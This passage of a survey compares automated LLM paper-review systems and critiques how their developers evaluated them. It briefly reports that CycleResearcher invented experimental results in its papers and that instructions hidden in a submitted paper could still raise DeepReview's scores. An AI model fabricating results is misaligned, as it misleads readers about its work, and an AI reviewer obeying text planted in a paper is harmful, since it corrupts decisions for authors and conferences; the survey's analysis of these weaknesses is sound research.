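At this stage *A* is given the questions and answers but not the paper. It first checks whether the answers are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes up to two follow-up questions, which *G* can divide further, and the merge happens after these are answered. On average, this happened for 38.54% of the questions that had sub-questions and added 25.6 questions per review. Unlike the first questions, the follow-ups can be based on the paper's contents, because the answers include information from its text. However, a wrong answer that sounds complete is unlikely to lead to a follow-up.

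The last step produces the review *R*:

$$R=A(P,\{(q_1,a_1),\dots,(q_n,a_n)\},f)$$

Here *P* is the complete paper, the pairs are the top-level questions with their merged answers, and *f* is the format instructions. Because the model has the full text, it can correct an answer based on the wrong three passages. But it must then process the same long text that the tree was meant to make manageable. The model also receives only the top-level answers, so a problem found at the bottom of a full tree reaches it only if both merges keep it.

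Chang and colleagues wrote two versions of the final prompt. The one for listing criticisms tells the model to disregard any answers that seem wrong after it has read the paper. The one for writing a full review omits this instruction and calls the answers "very helpful", so mistakes from lower in the tree may be more likely to reach a full review.

### What each part contributes

Chang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it, a method known as ablation. Their main measure was how well the system's criticisms matched those of the human reviewers, which they had merged into one list for each paper:

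$$J=\frac{M}{S+H-M}$$

*S* and *H* are the numbers of criticisms from the system and the humans. *M* is the number of criticisms in one list that have a match in the other. This number can differ between the two lists, because one broad comment can match several narrow ones, so *M* is the average of the two. If the system and the humans each make 10 criticisms and 3 on each side have a match, *J* is 3/17, or about 18%.

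| Version | Precision | Recall | Match with humans (*J*) | Rating error (mean absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TreeReview | 32.10% | 21.68% | 15.33% | 1.17 |
| Without follow-up questions | 26.06% | 19.58% | 12.98% | 1.40 |
| Without the tree | 13.49% | 15.76% | 7.93% | 1.88 |

Precision and recall treat the human criticisms as the complete list of real flaws. Without the tree, the system is a single prompt to the same model. The initial tree raises the match with human criticisms by about five percentage points, and the follow-ups add a little over two. Both parts help precision more than recall. The full system's precision is more than double that of the single prompt, while its recall is about six points higher. The main gain is therefore that a smaller share of its criticisms are ones no human made.

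This is fair evidence that the whole procedure helped Gemini-2.0-Flash, but weaker evidence that the tree itself did, because the full system also uses far more computation than a single prompt. A better control would merge many separate single-prompt reviews, using the same total number of tokens as the full system. Chang and colleagues don't report one.

The benefit may also depend on the underlying model. *ProReviewer* tested TreeReview on four models, and TreeReview's average quality score ranged from 0.29 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.55 with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

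### Token cost

TreeReview used an average of 458,968 tokens per paper to produce a list of criticisms, about 80% fewer than MARG's 2,314,052. MARG used 1,007,608 without its final check, so the check accounted for more than half of its tokens. Chang and colleagues measured a total for MARG well above the 1.29 million tokens that D'Arcy and colleagues reported, but they used different papers and a different model, and they had modified the rules for sending messages.

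TreeReview saves tokens because each leaf needs only three passages and the merges use short answers instead of the paper. It still uses many more tokens than a single prompt. In a full tree, the passages sent to the 60 leaves total about 184,000 tokens, nearly ten times the length of an average paper.

The reported total also seems to leave out the work of ranking the passages. Llama-3.1-8B scores every passage against every leaf question. For 60 leaves and a paper of 19,000 tokens, it must process more than a million tokens unless the program reuses earlier computation. This takes relatively little computation per token, since the model is small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, but leaving it out makes TreeReview look more efficient than it is.

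### Prompts in place of a training objective

Fine-tuned reviewers learn what a review should contain from human reviews or from a reward. TreeReview learns from neither, so its developers have to specify in the prompts what makes a good review.

The most important instruction is that the sub-questions of any question must cover all of its key aspects without overlapping. For the root question, the prompt gives novelty, quality, clarity and significance as examples of these aspects. The instruction determines what the system examines, much like a training objective. But TreeReview never measures how well its questions cover the paper, whereas training measures how far a model falls short of its objective and adjusts the model accordingly.

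The ban on overlap can also separate facts that belong together. *ProReviewer* gives the example of a paper that claims robustness across domains in its introduction but tests only one domain. In TreeReview, the claim might appear in one branch's findings and the single domain in another's. Because the branches don't share findings, the contradiction may go unnoticed until the final step, and it can be noticed then only if the merged answers still mention both facts.

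ProReviewer, the system the paper introduces, instead keeps a shared log of claims, open questions and notes. After reading each section, the model can mark an earlier claim as supported, weak or invalid and then choose what to read next. When both designs ran on Qwen3.5-397B without special training, ProReviewer scored 0.60 on average and TreeReview scored 0.55.

### How equal coverage could favour presentation

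The instruction to cover everything doesn't specify how much each aspect matters. Suppose the root has five branches, including one on clarity and one on methods. In a full tree, the clarity branch contains 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 of the 85 questions, or 20%, the same as the methods branch. A human reviewer who finds a doubtful step in a proof can spend the rest of their time on it. TreeReview can add follow-ups to the branch where the doubt arises, but it can't remove questions from the clarity branch to make room for them.

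Two other features could push in the same direction. The question generator's prompt tells it to leave out figures and tables, which makes it less likely to ask about the numbers behind a claim. And because each leaf question is answered from only three passages, the answer may often be that a detail is missing, which easily becomes a request for a fuller explanation. Chang and colleagues' sample review, of a paper that turns tables into images, lists nine weaknesses, all of which say that the paper lacks something, such as a justification, an analysis or a description. Some are serious, such as the first, where the review questions the assumption that distances between features of the data can become distances between pixels. Others ask for more detail about hyperparameters (settings researchers choose before training) or a deeper discussion section.

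All this is an inference from the design, and Chang and colleagues didn't test it. The prompt for listing criticisms also works against the effect, since it tells the model to prefer major problems to style or grammar. But the inference fits a later finding by Loc and colleagues that TreeReview, running on the small model Qwen3-14B, spent about 26% of its effort on formatting and clarity. If the design is the cause, a developer could easily fix it by editing the prompt to limit the clarity branch to a few questions.

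## DeepReview and reviewing with literature search and self-checks

*DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a literature search and a separate step for checking each criticism before it enters the review. TreeReview lacks both, and because it reads only the paper under review, it can't detect whether someone has already published the same idea. Unlike TreeReview, DeepReview relies on fine-tuning. The researchers had other language models write out the steps of a review for thousands of past submissions, then trained a model to reproduce those steps.

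### The chain of steps

Zhu and colleagues write the process as a chain:

$$q \to z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3 \to (s,a)$$

The paper *q* leads to a novelty check *z₁*, a review from several perspectives *z₂* and a reliability check *z₃*. The model then writes a final assessment *s*, which resembles an area chair's meta-review, and gives scores *a* for the paper overall and for its soundness, presentation and contribution. Each step can use the paper and everything written so far. The probability of a score is therefore

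$$p(a\mid q)\propto\int p(a\mid z_{1:3},q)\prod_{t=1}^{3}p(z_t\mid z_{<t},q)\,dZ$$

This averages over every chain of reasoning *Z* the model might write, giving more weight to more likely chains. A single run produces only one chain, so a mistake in the novelty check can carry through to the score.

The novelty check starts with three questions about the paper's research gap, new direction and method. A small model turns these questions into search terms and retrieves about 60 papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. A ranking model keeps the ten most relevant, and OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, writes a report on them. Of the five systems that Loc and colleagues tested, only DeepReview searches the literature.

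Such a search can refute a claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper with the same method, but finding none proves little, because the search may have missed such a paper.

### Making the training examples

OpenReview shows what reviewers concluded but not how they got there, so Zhu and colleagues had to generate the intermediate steps. They collected 18,976 submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025, with their reviews, rebuttals, meta-reviews and scores. This gave them 13,378 training examples, and they kept another 1,286 papers for testing. Several models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemini family wrote most of the synthetic text:

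| Part of the example | Model that wrote it | Main material it used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about novelty | Qwen-2.5-72B | The paper |
| Analysis of the paper | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Summaries and reviews of the paper |
| Search terms | Qwen-2.5-3B | The questions |
| Report on related work | OpenScholar-8B | The retrieved papers |
| Rewritten reviews | Qwen-2.5-72B | Each review and the authors' reply |
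| Reliability check | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | The criticisms and the paper |
| Final assessment | A Qwen model | The meta-review, reviews and results of the check |

To see how a criticism passes through these steps, suppose a paper presents a way to train image classifiers when some of the labels are wrong. The authors claim it copes with human labelling mistakes, but they test it only on labels they changed at random. A reviewer writes, "The experiments are too limited." In their rebuttal, the authors report a new test on photographs labelled by volunteers, where the method's advantage shrinks from four percentage points to one.

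The reviewer doesn't tell the authors what to do, but the rebuttal shows what would answer the objection. Zhu and colleagues use rebuttals to make the training reviews more actionable. They give Qwen-2.5-72B the review and the rebuttal, and it makes the criticism more specific and adds about 500 words of suggestions. In the example, it might write that the paper tests only random errors and that the authors should also use labels from volunteers, whose mistakes follow patterns. They instruct it to write as a reviewer who hasn't seen the rebuttal and never to hint that one exists.

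The same prompt instructs Qwen to remove confirmed misunderstandings. If the authors had replied that the volunteer test was already in an appendix, the criticism should disappear from the training data. This removes some invalid criticisms that SEA would have kept when merging reviews. But Qwen doesn't receive the paper at this stage, so it has to rely on the authors, who have an interest in calling a criticism a misunderstanding.

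Gemini then compares each criticism with the paper. It collects relevant passages, lists missing information, and labels the criticism valid, partially valid or invalid, with high, medium or low confidence. In this example, it would find the sentence about random changes and probably label the criticism valid with high confidence. Qwen uses the verdicts to write the final assessment, which includes the criticism and the suggested volunteer test.

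Finally, Qwen-2.5-72B removes examples that are incomplete or contradict themselves. This step doesn't check whether the contents are true, so an example that repeats the same mistake throughout can pass.

### Training and the three modes

Zhu and colleagues built DeepReviewer-14B by fine-tuning all the parameters of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They trained it for 23,500 steps with 16 examples per step, and randomly truncated examples longer than about 40,000 tokens.

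The researchers also removed some or all of the intermediate steps from copies of each example. The model thereby learned to work in three modes, which the user selects in the instructions:

| Mode | What the model writes | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Final assessment and scores | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | Several perspectives, reliability check, final assessment and scores | 8,000 tokens |
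| Best | All the steps, including a novelty check with a new literature search | 14,500 tokens |

The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.326 in Fast mode to 0.355 in Best mode (1 would mean identical rankings). Best mode produced nearly five times as much output for this gain of 0.029. Its correlation matches the model's result on 652 papers from ICLR 2024, and a single correlation from a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.04. If both modes rated the same papers, the comparison is more precise than that standard error suggests, but the gain is small either way.

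Fast mode writes none of the three intermediate steps and still reaches more than 90% of Best mode's correlation, so most of the model's ability to rank papers doesn't seem to depend on writing out its reasoning. The steps may still improve the criticisms, which this correlation doesn't measure.

In Standard mode, users can also set the number of simulated reviewers, from one to six. More reviewers tended to improve the scores, but results were less steady with numbers other than four. Zhu and colleagues attribute this unsteadiness to training data centred on about four reviewers per paper.

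### What synthetic reasoning can teach

Training on these examples can teach a model to work in a certain order, cite evidence and suggest a fix for each criticism. The fixes are probably the easiest part to learn because many recur. For instance, a paper that tests only one kind of labelling error usually needs a test on another.

Finding the flaw is harder to learn this way. In the invented example, the authors suggested testing on volunteers' labels after the review, but the training text attributes the idea to a reviewer reading the paper. DeepReviewer has no rebuttal when it reviews a new paper, so it has to predict what one would contain. It may correctly predict a routine experiment, but when a proof has a subtle error, the training text can give the correction without showing how a reviewer could find the error by reading the paper.

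Gemini's analysis of each paper has a similar weakness. Gemini receives summaries and reviews, with instructions to analyse them "as if reading complete academic manuscripts directly" and not to mention the reviews. The analysis therefore reads as if a reviewer were working towards a conclusion, although the model had the reviewers' conclusions from the start.

The reliability check also changes between training and use. In the training data, Gemini checks human reviewers' criticisms, but in use DeepReviewer checks its own. If it overlooks an appendix when it writes a criticism, it may well overlook the same appendix when it checks the criticism. Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in *ScholarPeer*. According to the LLM judge's explanations in their tests, DeepReviewer often called parameters missing when the paper stated them.

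Goyal and colleagues also reproduce one of DeepReviewer's reviews, of a paper on estimating the effects of treatments such as drug doses. The review includes confidence ratings for seven weaknesses, six high and one medium. All seven concern something the paper lacks or leaves unclear, such as an analysis of memory use or a discussion of missing data. The ratings seem to reflect confidence that something is missing, which is fairly easy to establish, rather than that its absence matters. Goyal and colleagues chose this review to contrast it with their own system's, so it may not be typical. But the pattern fits the prompt for the reliability check, under which missing citations, comparisons and specifications count as evidence for a criticism.

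The rewriting step may also make reviews long, since it calls for about 500 words of suggestions regardless of how many objections the original review had or how serious they were. In the same tests, DeepReviewer's reviews averaged 2,156 words, compared with 788 for human reviews.

In a case study, Zhu and colleagues had the Best mode review *CycleResearcher*, their own earlier paper. The rating was close to the human average, and the review raised several of the human reviewers' concerns, including computing costs and whether the method would work in other fields. The review also noted that the system had too few safeguards to ensure that its papers were factually correct. But the six weaknesses it listed did not include the much more specific and serious problem that CycleResearcher invented the experimental results in those papers.

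Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real reviewing and that the Best mode needs a lot of computation. They also found that instructions hidden in a paper could still raise its scores slightly. When discussing the case study, they add that the model may lack a specialist's technical depth.

### ScholarPeer: using search to find missing comparisons

ScholarPeer, a system from Google, needs no fine-tuning. In its main version, Gemini 3.1 Pro plays several roles with different prompts, and four of these roles gather information:

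- The summary agent extracts the paper's main claims, method and evidence.
- The literature agent identifies the subfield and searches for related work, then looks for gaps in the results and searches again. It accepts only leading conferences and the preprint server arXiv, and nothing published after the paper's submission date.
- The historian turns the search results into a chronological account of the subfield.
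- The baseline scout searches for the strongest methods on the benchmarks the paper uses, and lists methods and datasets that the authors left out.

Other agents use this information to write roughly ten questions. Some concern novelty, one for each contribution the paper claims, and the system answers these with further searches. It answers others, about technical soundness, from the paper's own methods and results. A final agent writes the review from the summary, the questions and answers, and the conference's reviewer guidelines.

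For the paper on wrong labels, the baseline scout might find that competing methods report results on a well-known set of volunteer-labelled photographs. A soundness question might then be whether random errors can support a claim about human mistakes. The review could name the missing dataset and explain why it matters. DeepReview's search is less suited to this because it supports the novelty report, while the scout looks for missing experiments.

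ScholarPeer makes about 20 model calls per paper and uses about 429,000 input and 26,000 output tokens, close to TreeReview's total. Goyal and colleagues put the cost at about $1.20 and the time at about ten minutes.

To test the parts, they removed one at a time and compared the resulting reviews with those of AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system that includes a reviewer. The table gives the percentage of 200 papers for which ScholarPeer's review won:

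| Version of ScholarPeer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85% |
| Without the historian | 81% |
| Without the literature agent | 79% |
| Without the baseline scout | 76% |
| Without the summary | 75% |
| Without questions and answers | 59% |

With 200 papers, each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the effect of the historian may be due to chance, but the effect of the questions is much too large for that. Removing one searching agent also may not show the full value of searching, because others can still search.

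Another comparison addresses this by giving the competing systems the same search tool. An LLM judge preferred ScholarPeer to a single Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewer for 73% of papers when the single reviewer couldn't search, and for 70% when it could. Search access therefore explains little of the judge's preference for ScholarPeer, and its method for choosing what to investigate probably explains more. In a smaller blind test, human experts also preferred ScholarPeer to each of five competitors.

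ScholarPeer writes its questions and final review from a summary of the paper, which can omit details that would remain in MARG's passages. The judge's explanations suggest that AI Scientist-v2 was sometimes better than ScholarPeer at noticing internal contradictions, such as mathematically impossible probability ratios. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to ScholarPeer's emphasis on outside sources, but the summary's omissions could also contribute.

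A search also can't find work that isn't publicly available. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, ScholarPeer's closest competitor, searches arXiv too, and lost to ScholarPeer by only 46% to 54% on 50 papers. Its website, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, warns that its reviews are probably less accurate in fields where researchers don't post recent work on arXiv. The same probably applies to ScholarPeer.

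### ReviewGrounder: correcting a fine-tuned draft

In *ReviewGrounder*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning only for a first draft. They trained Phi-4 on part of DeepReview's data, and they say it mainly learned how reviews are organised and worded. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, then improves the draft in three roles, one for finding related papers, one for checking the method and the claims of novelty, and one for comparing statements about the experiments with the reported results. Finally, it combines everything into a review.

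If the draft included only a general comment that the experiments on wrong labels were limited, the results check could add a list of the datasets and the fact that all of them have randomly changed labels. But the literature search retrieves only papers from 2023 onward, so it would miss a 2019 paper that already contained the method.

Li and colleagues score reviews on eight criteria, with a maximum of 14 points. The full system scored 10.77. The score fell to 10.66 without the literature search, 10.65 without the method check, and 10.02 without the results check. The search had a small effect partly because the criterion on comparisons is whether a review correctly discusses the comparisons already in the paper. A review therefore gets little credit for finding an important comparison that the paper omits.

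The checking model matters far more than the drafting model. When Li and colleagues replaced the checker, GPT-OSS-120B, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 6.59, below the 7.90 they measured for DeepReviewer-14B. Halving the size of the drafting model lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. A weak checker may therefore do more harm than good, while a developer can improve the system considerably by using a stronger checker without changing the design.

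These scores may favour ReviewGrounder, because GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the detailed criteria for each paper and scored the reviews. Human experts' scores closely matched the automatic ones on 120 papers, but the experts rated only ReviewGrounder's reviews, so the match doesn't show whether the scoring model is biased towards its own writing.

One criterion deducts up to two points for false statements, including claims that something is missing when the paper contains it. ReviewGrounder lost an average of 0.12 points and DeepReviewer-14B lost 0.19, but GPT-4.1 with a single prompt lost only 0.04. GPT-4.1 scored much lower on whether it tied its criticisms to evidence in the paper, so it may have made fewer specific statements that could be wrong.

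### Keeping a record of the evidence

*DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as DeepReview, uses an unmodified 196-billion-parameter model instead of a fine-tuned one. The model first lists the paper's claims, the evidence for them and the risks. It then plans what to verify, searches according to the plan and links its criticisms to places in the paper. The system releases a review only if it meets minimum requirements for coverage and traceability. On 134 ICLR 2025 submissions, the system covered 37.26% of major issues, compared with 23.57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

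*ProReviewer* cites entries in its log for every strength and weakness it lists, so a reader can check its criticisms more quickly. In a human audit, the cited entries supported 98.3% of the points in its reviews, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. A criticism can therefore follow correctly from an entry that misstates the paper.

Separate checking programs have difficulties too. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) inserted false statements into human reviews and found that existing detectors had trouble telling them from legitimate criticism. *FactReview* (2026) tests some claims by running code, and its literature check can report that the evidence is insufficient, which is not one of DeepReview's three verdicts.

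*Peerify* (2026) splits each review comment into individual claims, retrieves relevant passages from the reviewed paper and decides whether they support each claim. In tests on 800 claims from NeurIPS and ICLR reviews, ambiguous and interpretive claims remained difficult. In the invented example, a program can look up whether the authors tested only random errors, but no passage in the paper can establish whether the experiments are "too limited", because that depends on how much testing the paper's claim requires.

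## What the developers' own tests show

Developers have mostly tested their reviewers in four ways. They measure how much a generated review overlaps with human reviews, how closely its scores agree with human scores, how often an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares reviews) prefers it, and how often people prefer it in small blind comparisons. The new system usually wins, but sometimes it scores well for something other than finding flaws, and sometimes the competitor runs on a much weaker model.

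### Overlap with human reviews

Gao and colleagues compared Reviewer2's output with human reviews using BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and short phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. They scored each generated review against the human review it matched best. These are the results for ICLR papers, with every version running on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Version | BLEU | ROUGE-1 (single words) | BERTScore |
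|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, extracts from the paper | 8.15 | 29.93 | 68.45 |
| One fine-tuned model, extracts | 12.53 | 39.63 | 79.40 |
| One fine-tuned model, full paper | 15.08 | 40.77 | 81.18 |
| Reviewer2, full paper | 16.94 | 44.58 | 83.61 |

Reviewer2 had the highest score on every measure in all six groups of conferences, including four that supplied no training papers. This is good evidence that aspect prompts and full text both help a small model write something that resembles a human review. But fine-tuning alone raised BERTScore by 11 points, while the aspect prompts added 2.4. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on whether the text reads like a conference review at all.

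Sharing words with a human review is a poor sign that a criticism is right. Suppose a human reviewer writes, "The proof of Theorem 2 holds only when the noise is independent." The sentence "The proof of Theorem 2 holds even when the noise is not independent" contradicts the reviewer but contains 11 of the reviewer's 12 words. "Your argument breaks down if errors are correlated" agrees with the reviewer but contains none of them.

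BERTScore should handle such paraphrases better, but Chang and colleagues found that it drops only slightly when the generated and human reviews are about different papers. Scores fell by 1.79 to 2.63 points, from starting values of about 84 to 85. A small difference in BERTScore can still be real, because scores tend to fall within a narrow range. But the best and worst of the seven systems and variants they tested differed by just 1.4 points, which is less than the drop from comparing reviews of different papers.

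The best BERTScore in that test, 85.29, came from a single prompt containing ICLR's reviewer guide and two sample reviews. TreeReview, running on the same Gemini model, scored 85.27, but human evaluators preferred its reviews about two-thirds of the time. Overlap scores can show that a model has learned the form and usual subject matter of reviews, but they may not reflect differences in quality that people notice.

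Chang and colleagues therefore compared criticisms as well as wording. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the major human criticisms of each of the 80 papers, an average of 9.5 per paper after merging, and looked for matches among each system's criticisms. A match had to be at least moderately related to the human criticism and at least as specific.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TreeReview | 32.1% | 21.7% |
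| MARG | 13.4% | 24.0% |
| Single prompt asking for weaknesses | 9.5% | 9.9% |

TreeReview raised about two of the nine or ten criticisms that human reviewers made of a typical paper, and about two-thirds of its criticisms matched none of the human ones. MARG found slightly more of the human criticisms but made many more comments that matched none. Which system is better depends on whether the user minds reading the extra comments.

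This test is more informative than word overlap because it compares the reviews' criticisms, though some of the unmatched criticisms may be correct. The matching rule also counts a sound criticism as a miss if it is vaguer than the human version. Chang and colleagues checked the extraction and merging by hand in 15 cases and found them reliable, but don't report a similar check of the matching.

### Agreement with human scores

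Zhu and colleagues compared DeepReviewer-14B's ratings of their 1,286 test papers with the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 10. The other systems tested included a 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer and two systems that rely on prompts, AgentReview and the reviewer from the original AI Scientist.

| System | Mean squared error, 2024 | Mean squared error, 2025 | Rank correlation, 2024 | Rank correlation, 2025 |
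|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CycleReviewer (70B) | 2.49 | 2.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| AgentReview on DeepSeek-V3 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| AI Scientist on DeepSeek-R1 | 4.16 | 4.77 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| AI Scientist on OpenAI's o1 | 4.34 | 4.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DeepReviewer's rating error is less than a third of that of the AI Scientist running on o1, but its advantage in ranking papers is much smaller. A system can have a lower rating error than another and still be worse at ranking. Suppose human reviewers give four papers average scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8. A system that gives every paper 5.5 has a mean squared error of 3.25 but doesn't rank the papers at all. A system that gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10 ranks them perfectly, but its error is 4 because every score is two points too high.

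A model fine-tuned on thousands of ICLR scores learns what a typical score is, while a prompted model has to estimate it without that training. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, the AI Scientist's reviewer gave papers an average score of 6.76 when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, while the human average for the 1,286 papers was 5.33. If that gap of about 1.4 points holds across the whole test set, it accounts for about 2 points (1.4 squared) of this version's mean squared error of 4.7 to 4.8, and a developer could remove that part of the error by subtracting a constant from every score.

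Results from *ProReviewer* also suggest that a system can write good criticisms without scoring papers accurately. When the system ran on Qwen3.5-397B without special training, LLM judges rated the text of its reviews above that of three competing designs on the same model. But its scores for the papers were the furthest from the human scores, differing by about 2.5 points on average. A trained version using a model with only 8 billion parameters was off by about 1.1 points.

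Automated reviewers can get closer to human scores without training. In Chang and colleagues' tests, TreeReview, which uses no training, had a mean absolute error of 1.17 points, the same as SEA-E's. The error for the single prompt with the reviewer guide was 2.26 points.

Rank correlation is a better test of whether a system can tell good papers from bad ones. DeepReviewer's rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 show some ability, but they are well below the 0.586 correlation between the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021. Its lead over the prompted systems is also uncertain. Those systems appear to have been tested on only about 100 papers each, since their accuracy figures match samples of that size (57.43%, for instance, is 58 out of 101), and a correlation from 100 papers has a standard error of about 0.1.

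Another of Zhu and colleagues' measures supports the same conclusion. In 64.0% of pairs of ICLR 2025 papers, DeepReviewer gave the higher rating to the paper that human reviewers preferred. The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on o1, did so in 63.2% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

### Comparing accuracy with always rejecting

Zhu and colleagues also compared the systems' accept-or-reject decisions with ICLR's. DeepReviewer matched ICLR's decision on 68.8% of the ICLR 2025 papers, the highest accuracy of any system they tested. But ICLR had accepted only 31.1% of these papers, so rejecting every paper would have been 68.9% accurate. The ICLR 2024 test set had more accepted papers (43.7%), and DeepReviewer's accuracy of 64.1% was 7.8 points higher than the 56.3% from rejecting every paper.

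The F1 score is a partial answer to this problem. For a single outcome, such as acceptance, it combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhu and colleagues don't say which version of F1 they used, but their figures are consistent with an average of the F1 scores for acceptance and rejection. A program that always rejects would score 0.82 for rejection and 0 for acceptance, an average of 0.41. DeepReviewer scored 0.62 on the 2025 papers.

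If this reading is right, the published accuracy and F1 score together imply approximately these counts:

| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer accepts | 86 | 87 | 173 |
| DeepReviewer rejects | 111 | 350 | 461 |
| Total | 197 | 437 | 634 |

ICLR accepted about half of the papers that DeepReviewer would accept, compared with 31% of papers chosen at random. DeepReviewer's decisions are therefore informative, even though it is no more accurate than a program that never reads a paper. It would also reject more than half of the papers that ICLR accepted.

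Human committees hardly do better by the same standard. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, and rejecting everything would have matched one committee's decisions 77% of the time and the other's 78%. Accuracy is a weak measure when most papers are rejected, so the committees' agreement on acceptances is more informative. Committee B accepted 48% of the papers that committee A accepted, but only 22% of papers overall. That is a larger improvement over chance than DeepReviewer's, though the two conferences and their acceptance rates differ.

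### What LLM judges prefer

Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Reviewer2's reviews with those from its simpler variants, using 100 randomly chosen reviews for each method. GPT-4 read the paper and two reviews, then chose the more accurate review, judging by faithfulness, coverage, coherence and specificity. It preferred Reviewer2's reviews to each variant's more often than the reverse. The variants ran on the same small model as Reviewer2, so the result supports its design but doesn't show how it compares with other developers' systems. Gao and colleagues don't mention randomising the order of the two reviews, a common precaution because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

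Chang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro rate reviews from 0 to 10 on eight qualities. TreeReview got the highest overall score, 8.18, and its specificity score was 12% above the best competitor's. The judge's ratings were very consistent across three runs, with a reliability coefficient of 0.96, but consistent ratings can still be biased.

TreeReview ran on Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the judge was also a Gemini model. The prompted competitors ran on Gemini-2.0-Flash too, so a bias toward Gemini's style wouldn't explain TreeReview's lead over them. That bias could have widened its lead over Reviewer2 and SEA-E, which run on other companies' models and were already at a disadvantage because they have only 7 billion parameters.

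DeepReview's best-known result is that an LLM judge preferred it to the AI Scientist's reviewer on o1 for 88% of papers. The judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, received the paper and the two reviews in random order and could declare a tie. Zhu and colleagues also report its verdicts on separate qualities, and these show where the 88% came from. The table gives DeepReviewer's wins and losses on ICLR 2024 papers, and the rest were ties:

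| Quality | Against o1: wins | Against o1: losses | Against Gemini: wins | Against Gemini: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive value | 90% | 7% | 53% | 18% |
| Analytical depth | 88% | 7% | 53% | 21% |
| Plausibility | 52% | 4% | 25% | 11% |
| Technical accuracy | 25% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Overall | 88% | 7% | 59% | 26% |

DeepReviewer beat o1 mainly on the usefulness and depth of its comments. The judge declared a tie on technical accuracy for most papers. These results fit DeepReview's training data, which pairs criticisms with long suggestions. A review with more suggestions can easily seem more constructive, even if its criticisms are no more accurate.

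There is also a conflict of interest, because the judging model had helped write DeepReview's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model, such as one in the same family. It also found this bias harder to detect than previously known biases.

DeepReview is an example of the closest of these relationships, since the same model did both jobs. The size of the effect is unknown. It may be limited, because a Qwen model produced the rewritten human reviews and the final assessments, the texts closest to what the judge compared.

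Zhu and colleagues argue that the judge was objective because it preferred DeepReviewer even to the AI Scientist's reviewer running on Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, the judge's own model. But both systems in that comparison are connected to the judge, whereas only DeepReviewer is in the comparison with o1. DeepReviewer's win rate also fell from 88% against o1 to 59% against Gemini. Gemini may have written better reviews than o1, or the judge may have preferred its own style, and the test can't separate these explanations.

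More reassuringly, their judge preferred DeepReviewer to AgentReview for 97% of papers when AgentReview ran on the same Gemini model, so it doesn't favour everything that model writes. The 88% may still be right, but it is weak evidence until an unrelated judge repeats the comparison.

*ProReviewer* reduced this risk by averaging the scores of three judges, none of which was the underlying model of a competing system. Two were general models, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-V4 flash, and the third was RevUtil, a model trained on human ratings of reviews. The judges sometimes gave very different scores, which the averages don't show. On verifiability (how well a review supports its claims), DeepSeek gave the trained version of ProReviewer 0.61 out of 1, GPT gave it 0.42 and RevUtil gave it 0.16.

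RevUtil also gave AgentReview an average score of 0.35 with Qwen3-8B but only 0.12 with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, while the other judges put the larger model well ahead. The overall order of the leading systems barely changed when the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness, which makes the broad ranking more credible than any single score.

### Blind comparisons by people

Human comparisons avoid a model judge's preference for reviews written by related models, but they are labor-intensive and therefore small. Chang and colleagues recruited five volunteers from their academic networks, three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, all with reviewing experience. For each of 20 papers, two volunteers independently compared pairs of reviews without knowing which system had written them.

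A system earned a full point for a paper only if both volunteers preferred its review. If they disagreed or both saw a tie, each system got half a point. The resulting "win rate" includes these half points, so a system that won a quarter of the papers outright and split the rest would score 62.5%.

On this scale, TreeReview scored between 66% and 90% for full reviews. It scored 90% against Reviewer2, which ran on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so that result reflects the underlying models at least as much as the designs. The comparison with the single prompt that included the reviewer guide, where TreeReview scored 66%, is a better test of its design because both ran on the same Gemini model.

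With 20 papers, a result of 66% could have a standard error of up to about 11 percentage points, so it suggests that the design helps but doesn't show by how much. In a separate comparison of lists of criticisms, TreeReview got 57.5% against MARG on the same model, which is too close to 50% to establish a difference, but it used only about a fifth as many tokens.

The volunteers gave the same verdict 75% of the time. They judged full reviews on thoroughness, constructiveness and specificity, but judged only the lists of criticisms on accuracy. The comparison of full reviews therefore shows which ones experienced readers find more useful, but a reader could prefer a detailed review that contains a mistake.

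### ProReviewer's tests of earlier systems

ProReviewer's developers tested several earlier systems under the same conditions. They used papers from ICLR 2025 for training and 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026 for testing. They also matched each human review to the version of the paper the reviewer had read. ICLR lets authors revise their papers during the rebuttal, so without this step a system might lose marks for failing to raise a problem the authors had already fixed.

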